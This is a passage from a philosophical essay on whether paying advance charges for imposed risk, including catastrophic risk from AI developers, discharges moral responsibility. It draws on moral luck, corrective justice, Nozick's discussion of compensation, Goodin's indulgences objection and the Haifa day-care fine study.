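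The states have concentrated on reporting and verification. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut will license up to five organizations to verify AI systems in a trial that begins in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and a successful verification will count as evidence in a company's favor if someone sues it. The nonprofit Fathom developed this approach and sponsored Allen's paper, which supports it.

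In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to use licensed verifiers. Weil wants lawmakers to require liability insurance instead.

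## Whether paying for a risk discharges responsibility for it

The arguments for advance charges have so far concerned incentives and money for victims. They leave open the moral questions of whether a company that has hurt nobody owes anything, and whether paying entitles it to keep endangering people.

### Two careless drivers

Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, imagines two drivers named Fate and Fortune, who each glance at a shop window when they should be watching the road. Fortune drives on and nothing happens. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will never walk again and sues him for $5 million. Fate faces ruin although he was no more careless than Fortune, who owes nothing.

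Philosophers call this moral luck, because people blame Fate more than Fortune for something that neither could control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in 1976. Williams thought morality appeals to people partly because it is supposedly immune to luck, and so offers "solace to a sense of the world's unfairness" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*).

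A pool would charge careless drivers the same amount whether or not they injured anyone. Suppose 10,000 drivers glance away and one causes a $5 million injury. If each paid $500 into a fund, the victim would receive the full amount and nobody would pay extra for being unlucky. Schroeder (1990), in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks*, defends this kind of liability, arguing that people control the risks they take but not the results. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006), in *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, also question whether the present system is fair, drawing on a distinction between burdens people choose and burdens that come from luck.

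Liability insurance already does much of what the pool would do, since Fate's insurer pays the $5 million and both men pay premiums. However, careful drivers pay premiums too. Waldron asks whether the liability behind the insurance is fair. Most people would be glad that Fate had insurance, which suggests they do not think he deserves to lose $5 million for a glance.

Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law, discussed a pool funded by everyone at fault, whether or not they had caused an injury. He first held that justice requires somebody to make up a wrongful loss, but not necessarily the wrongdoer. Perry, in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, calls this Coleman's "annulment" theory. Under this theory, the pool is as just as a lawsuit because both make up the victim's loss. In his 1992 book *Risks and Wrongs*, Coleman added that wrongdoers have a duty of their own to repair the losses they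 cause. He still accepted that a society may replace lawsuits with another way of dealing with accidents, as New Zealand largely did for personal injuries in the 1970s.

The practical problem with such a pool is identifying the 9,999 drivers who, like Fortune, glance away without causing an accident. Nobody investigates those glances, and the drivers have no reason to report them. This matters less for reactors or AI developers, because there are few enough of them to inspect.

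Moral luck also does not explain why a careful company should pay. Fate and Fortune were both at fault, but an advance charge would cover the risk that remains after a company has taken every reasonable precaution. The case for charging that company is the same as for strict liability. The company profits from the danger, and if it does not pay for it, other people will.

### Why the law waits for an injury

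On the usual account of corrective justice, a wrongdoer must repair the loss he has caused to a particular victim. In Jeremy Waldron's example, two drivers, Fate and Fortune, are equally careless, but only Fate hits a motorcyclist. The motorcyclist has a complaint against Fate but not against Fortune, so it seems odd to charge both drivers the same amount.

In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) reach a similar conclusion from a different theory, which they call civil recourse. On their view, private injury law gives people a way to act against those who have wronged them. Criminal law punishes attempted murder, but a person cannot sue for attempted negligence. They note that this difference is hard to explain if the law's purpose is deterrence, since an economist would want to deter Fortune as much as Fate. It makes sense if the purpose is to let victims respond, because Fortune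 has no victim.

Their argument counts against letting pedestrians sue Fortune, but not against letting the state charge him. Governments already punish drunk drivers who get home safely. In a lecture on the morality of climate change, the philosopher John Broome separates the duty to make the world better from other moral duties, and assumes that governments have that duty at least toward their own citizens. A government could therefore charge a company for risk to prevent accidents, even if the company owes nobody compensation. But if preventing accidents is the only justification, paying the charge does not settle any claim the people at risk may have.

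American courts are divided over whether people can sue before they are hurt. The dispute now centers on medical monitoring, such as regular scans for someone who has breathed in a dangerous chemical. A proposed rule in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, would let people recover the cost of monitoring if the exposure had significantly increased their risk of a serious disease. *Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2024) points out that this breaks with the traditional requirement that a person already be injured. *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring* (Geistfeld, 2024) replies that a negligent company should pay for monitoring that would reasonably reduce future harm, and that there is no principled reason to put present injuries ahead of future ones.

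Paying for medical monitoring is similar to paying a risk charge that funds prevention. But a patient who needs scans has an expense today, so a court could make the company pay for them and still deny that it would owe anything for risk alone.

### Whether risk is itself a harm

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argued that endangering people harms them. If so, Fortune has victims after all. On this view, a factory leak that exposes 1,000 people to a chemical harms all of them, even though only ten will get a disease from it.

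An essay in the law journal Lex Loci (2013) recounts an objection from Stephen Perry. If the laws of nature already determine who will fall ill, the leak has harmed ten people and left 990 untouched, and the "risk" to the 990 only reflects what nobody knows yet. Finkelstein answers that this matters only if injuries are the sole harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute. The reply is fair, but it does not identify anything the 990 have lost.

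Other critics agree with Perry's conclusion. *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (Scheuerman, 2024) holds that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests. *Risk, Death and Harm* (Adler, 2003) objects to treating a frequency as a harm. If ten in every 1,000 people fall ill, that is a fact about the group and may not be a misfortune for each member.

Someone can also wrong a person without harming him. In Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices her. Rowe thinks it plausible that the driver wrongs the pedestrian, and treats whether she harms him as a separate question. The wrong alone could justify a charge, though this reasoning would not justify charging a company whose risk was reasonable.

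The critics seem right about people like Adam, but someone who imposes a risk may owe a debt for it even if the risk is not itself a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend David McCarthy's proposal that existing law reflects a basic norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose. On this view, a company that can pay every victim in full has already given everyone it endangers something like a free insurance policy. A judgment-proof company has not given them this protection. The firm with $2 billion that might cause $200 billion of harm leaves 99 percent of the expected loss with other people, and a firm that might cause extinction leaves them all of it. Those people have a good claim to be paid something now, because they will get little or nothing later.

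### Nozick on risk and compensation

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known discussion of whether paying for a risk makes it permissible to impose. Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, thought of each person's rights as a boundary. He asked whether others may cross it if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave that person no worse off than if no one had crossed it.

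Nozick's chapter *Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk* gives several reasons why someone can have a complaint even if compensation leaves them no worse off. One is that the party who acts can take all the gains. If a company would pay up to $1,000 to store waste on your land and you would accept $100, a negotiated price would fall somewhere in between. If the company can act first and then pay full compensation, it pays $100 and keeps the whole $900 gain.

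Another reason is that money cannot make up for some injuries. A rule that lets people cause such injuries only if they pay full compensation in effect forbids them, because nobody can meet that condition.

But Nozick also thought it would be too strict to forbid every act the victims had not agreed to. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victims will be, or reaching them would cost more than the act is worth. He considered three rules for acts that are merely risky. The table applies them to the factory leak, assuming that the disease does $1 million of harm to each person who gets it.

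| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forbid the act | The factory may not use the chemical, and the state punishes it for doing so even if nobody falls ill |
| Permit it if the factory pays those it harms | Ten people receive $1 million each |
| Permit it if the factory pays everyone at risk | 1,000 people receive $10,000 each |

The factory pays $10 million whether it compensates the ten people who fall ill or all 1,000 at risk, and Nozick shows that people could turn one arrangement into the other. The 1,000 could pool their payments and give $1 million to each person who fell ill. Or someone with a right to $1 million if she fell ill could sell that right in advance for up to $10,000.

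When the risk is of death, Nozick suggests that paying everyone at risk may be the next best thing to compensating the dead, but working out who has endangered whom, and by how much, would be enormously expensive. He compares this with a cheaper idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which people let one another impose ordinary risks, such as those of driving, without payment. Nozick finds this less fair because, for example, a child who dies in a road accident never got to impose any risks in return.

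Nozick also asks whether a society may stop people from taking risks they could not pay for. He worries about the loss of freedom, because many of these people would never hurt anyone. An epileptic might drive safely all his life, so those who ban him from driving should compensate him for the disadvantage. But Nozick does not think neighbors owe anything to a manufacturer they stop from using an unusually dangerous process. On that view, a government could refuse to let an uninsured company run a catastrophic risk without compensating it for lost profits.

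Nozick never found a principled line between risks that violate rights and risks that do not. A threshold of expected harm cannot supply one in a tradition where even stealing a penny violates someone's rights. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) argues that Nozick's project of justifying a minimal state fails at every step, but his points about compensation do not depend on that project's success.

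### Fear that nobody pays for

Nozick argues that the public has a reason to forbid some attacks even when every victim is compensated, because the possibility of attack also frightens people who are never attacked. Suppose a man tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that he will give you $2,000 if he does, which would fully make up for the injury. You would still spend the month afraid. If the law allowed this, everyone would be afraid, but attackers would compensate only the people they attacked. The argument doesn't apply to every violation, since few people would be frightened to hear that someone might borrow their car and pay them for the trouble.

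Thousands of risky acts together are frightening, even if each one is so unlikely to hurt anyone that it would cause no fear alone. Nozick thought banning them all would be needlessly strict, since people could safely tolerate some of them. Taxing each act would require a central authority, which his imagined stateless society lacked. Real countries have one, so a charge on each contributor to the risk is a natural way for them to deal with this problem.

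But fear is an unreliable guide to which risks are wrong. Nozick himself wondered whether people who grew up among frequent dangers would stop noticing them. A company could also prevent fear by keeping its risks secret, which would make its conduct worse. A risk can therefore be unacceptable even if nobody fears it, though widespread fear is still a good reason to forbid something or charge more for it.

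### Selling indulgences

The philosopher Robert Goodin compared pollution taxes to indulgences, which the medieval Church sold to sinners who wanted to shorten their punishment after death. He set out the comparison in *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994) and in an earlier version that Sharon Beder's *Market Based Solutions* (1996) summarizes. His objections fit a charge for catastrophic risk quite well:

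- The Church could not sell God's forgiveness, and a government cannot sell permission to destroy what does not belong to it.
- Some permissions should not go to whoever can pay the most for them.
- A charge makes a wrong look like an approved activity.
- Nature can absorb some pollution, but this does not explain why the people who pay should be the ones to use up that capacity.
- Money paid to people cannot repair a wrong done to nature, and may not make up for what people themselves lose.

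Dirix et al. (2016) present the first of these as an argument about ownership, which holds that neither a polluter nor a regulator has the standing to pardon harm to nature. A government that charged for a risk of human extinction would similarly be selling permission to endanger people who never authorized the sale.

The best answer to Goodin's objection is that polluters were already polluting for free. A tax removes that advantage and gives them a reason to pollute less, whereas an indulgence gave sinners no reason to sin less. A charge can also be combined with other rules. American nuclear operators pay for insurance, but they also need a license, and the regulator can shut down an unsafe plant even if its premiums are fully paid. The objection is much stronger against a scheme that requires only payment.

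A fee is the price of something the law permits, while a fine is a penalty for something it forbids, though the two may cost the same. *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (Heutel and Kelleher, 2024) describes a common complaint that pollution taxes put a "nonjudgmental fee" where there should be a fine that condemns the polluter. The complaint is more persuasive for acts like throwing litter from a car, which is wrong every time, than for emitting a little carbon dioxide, which people do harmlessly whenever they breathe. Most research and industry is like emitting carbon dioxide, in that some risk is unavoidable and it is wrong only to impose too much. A company that skips a cheap and obvious precaution is more like the litterer, so a fine suits it better.

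### The day-care fine

Critics of pollution taxes also worry that a price will drive out people's sense of duty. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the most famous evidence, from a 20-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six centers chosen at random began to charge parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. The other four centers made no change. The six centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

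| Weeks | Late arrivals per week, six centers with the fine | Late arrivals per week, four other centers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. One possible explanation is that parents had felt they should not take advantage of a generous teacher. The fine turned her time into a service they could buy, and they kept seeing it that way even when the price fell to zero.

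Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on information rather than duty. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and a center might have expelled their child. Parents could infer from the fine that they would face nothing worse than a small charge. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their evidence could not rule out either explanation.

The fine was also small compared with a babysitter's pay of 15 to 20 shekels an hour or a parking fine of 75. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have worked. When a French city later fined late parents, lateness fell. That fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The city also explained the trouble lateness caused staff, and it could exclude a child as a last resort.

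In another experiment by the same researchers, students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who earned nothing extra. Very small payments may therefore be worse than none, which is a concern if AI developers pay only a thousandth of the expected loss, as suggested. But a developer's managers already treat safety partly as a cost, and a fee that fell by $195 million if the company halved its risk would get their attention. The danger is greater with a flat charge, because managers might think that by paying it they had already done enough.

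### Paying people before a disaster kills them

If a disaster would kill everyone, only people now living with the risk can be compensated. For a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction, the fee comes to about $10 for each person alive. Most proposals would not give people that $10. Trout would spend part of the fee on safety research, and Farquhar and colleagues would send it to agencies that fight pandemics.

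This would pass a test in economics that Heutel and Kelleher discuss. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Heutel and Kelleher know of no moral philosopher who accepts the test, since a policy could pass even if it made the richest people richer at the expense of the poorest. In Nozick's example of airport noise, by contrast, flights should continue only if passengers gain more than residents lose, and passengers should then actually pay the residents.

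Spending the fee on prevention is still easier to defend than adding it to general revenue. It benefits the people at risk in every country, without the cost of sending eight billion small payments. If research costing $10 per person reduced the danger by more than one in a million, most people would be better off with the research than with the cash, although someone else would have made that choice for them.

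Nozick's method of selling a right to later payment does not work for extinction, because nobody would buy a right to be paid after everyone is dead. A right to $10 million if you die in an ordinary accident does have a market price, because the buyer will be alive to collect.

Even advance payment stops working when the risk is large. Let a person's life as it is now have a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and let M be the value of her life with all the money she could ever use. She will accept a risk p of death for some sum of money only if

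(1 − p) × M ≥ 1, or p ≤ 1 − 1/M.

If money could make her life at most 25 percent better, M is 1.25 and she will refuse any risk above 20 percent, however much she is offered. A formula that multiplied the risk by $10 million would set a fee of $3 million for a 30 percent risk, but that payment would not compensate her. Most proposed charges concern far smaller risks. Compensation would also have to cover more than her own death, because she may care about her children's lives and whether humanity has a future.

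A child born next year will live with the risk from a model trained this year, but no payment made today can go directly to that child or to anyone else not yet born. Some philosophers think that nobody can wrong a person who will never exist, which would mean that extinction does not wrong the generations it prevents. That view does not apply to the child, who will exist and bear the risk.

### Whether a vote can replace consent

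Paying for a risk matters less if people agree to it. Nozick thought consent entirely removed the objection to imposing a risk, but nobody can get the consent of eight billion people. A single person could also block a valuable project by holding out for a larger payment.

Fried's exchange of ordinary risks is an attempt to do without explicit consent. It works fairly well for driving, because most adults both impose the risk and benefit from being able to drive. It works badly for a technology that a few companies develop and that endangers everyone, since almost nobody can impose a similar risk in return. Defenders of the technology could answer that people benefit in other ways. If it led to cheap cures for common diseases, someone who had never heard of the companies might gain far more than she lost by bearing the risk. That argument depends on the benefits reaching her, and future cures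 are as uncertain as the risk.

An elected government can decide on behalf of people who disagree, as it does when it sets a speed limit knowing that a lower one would save lives. Such decisions seem legitimate when the people at risk can vote on them and share in the benefits. They are also easier to defend when everyone bears about the same risk. Judge McMillan objected to the nuclear liability cap partly because it placed the cost on those who happened to live downwind. An extinction risk does not fall on a minority within a country in this way.

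A vote in Congress to accept the risk would leave out about 96 percent of the people whom an American company might kill, since Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population. An international agreement would cover more of them, though many governments do not represent their people and none can consult future generations. A country might reply that rivals would develop the technology anyway. If true, this weakens the case for one country stopping alone, but it does not mean that anyone has agreed to the risk.

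### A payer with a tiny share

Suppose 10,000 companies each add a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster, as in the earlier example. If one of them pays its $100,000 in full, there is a good case that it has done its part. Nobody can live without imposing some risk on others, and if every contributor paid as much, the charges would cover the whole expected loss. Stopping this one company would also barely reduce the danger.

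Whether paying discharges responsibility depends on how the charge works. If a company could remove $100,000 of expected harm for $5,000, an accurate charge would lead it to do so. Under a flat charge, it could pay, skip the precaution and leave the harm in place. A company that knows its true risk is ten times the official estimate also pays too little if its charge is based on that estimate. A payer therefore still has to take cheap precautions that the formula overlooks, and to tell the regulator what it knows about its risk.

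The payment might offset the risk as well as compensate for it. If the government spends the $100,000 on research that lowers the chance of disaster by the same one in a million that the company added, the total danger does not rise. Critics of carbon offsets object that offsets often help different people from those whom the emissions hurt. That objection is weaker when a danger threatens everyone, because the research protects the same people whom the company endangers.

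The idea that preventing one death can offset the wrong of causing another seems to imply that a murderer could make up for his crime by donating to a hospital. One reply is that a murderer picks out a victim and intends the death, while the company adds a tiny risk to everyone and intends no harm. This reply seems right for a risk of one in a million, but it is less convincing when a company knowingly creates a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and then pays for research that might remove a similar chance elsewhere.

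If all 10,000 companies pay and none reduces its risk, the yearly chance of disaster is still about 1 percent. Each company has paid for its own share, but nobody has decided that the total is acceptable, and one small company cannot decide that for everyone. It can support a limit on the total, and it has no good grounds to complain if the government sets a limit that requires it to stop.
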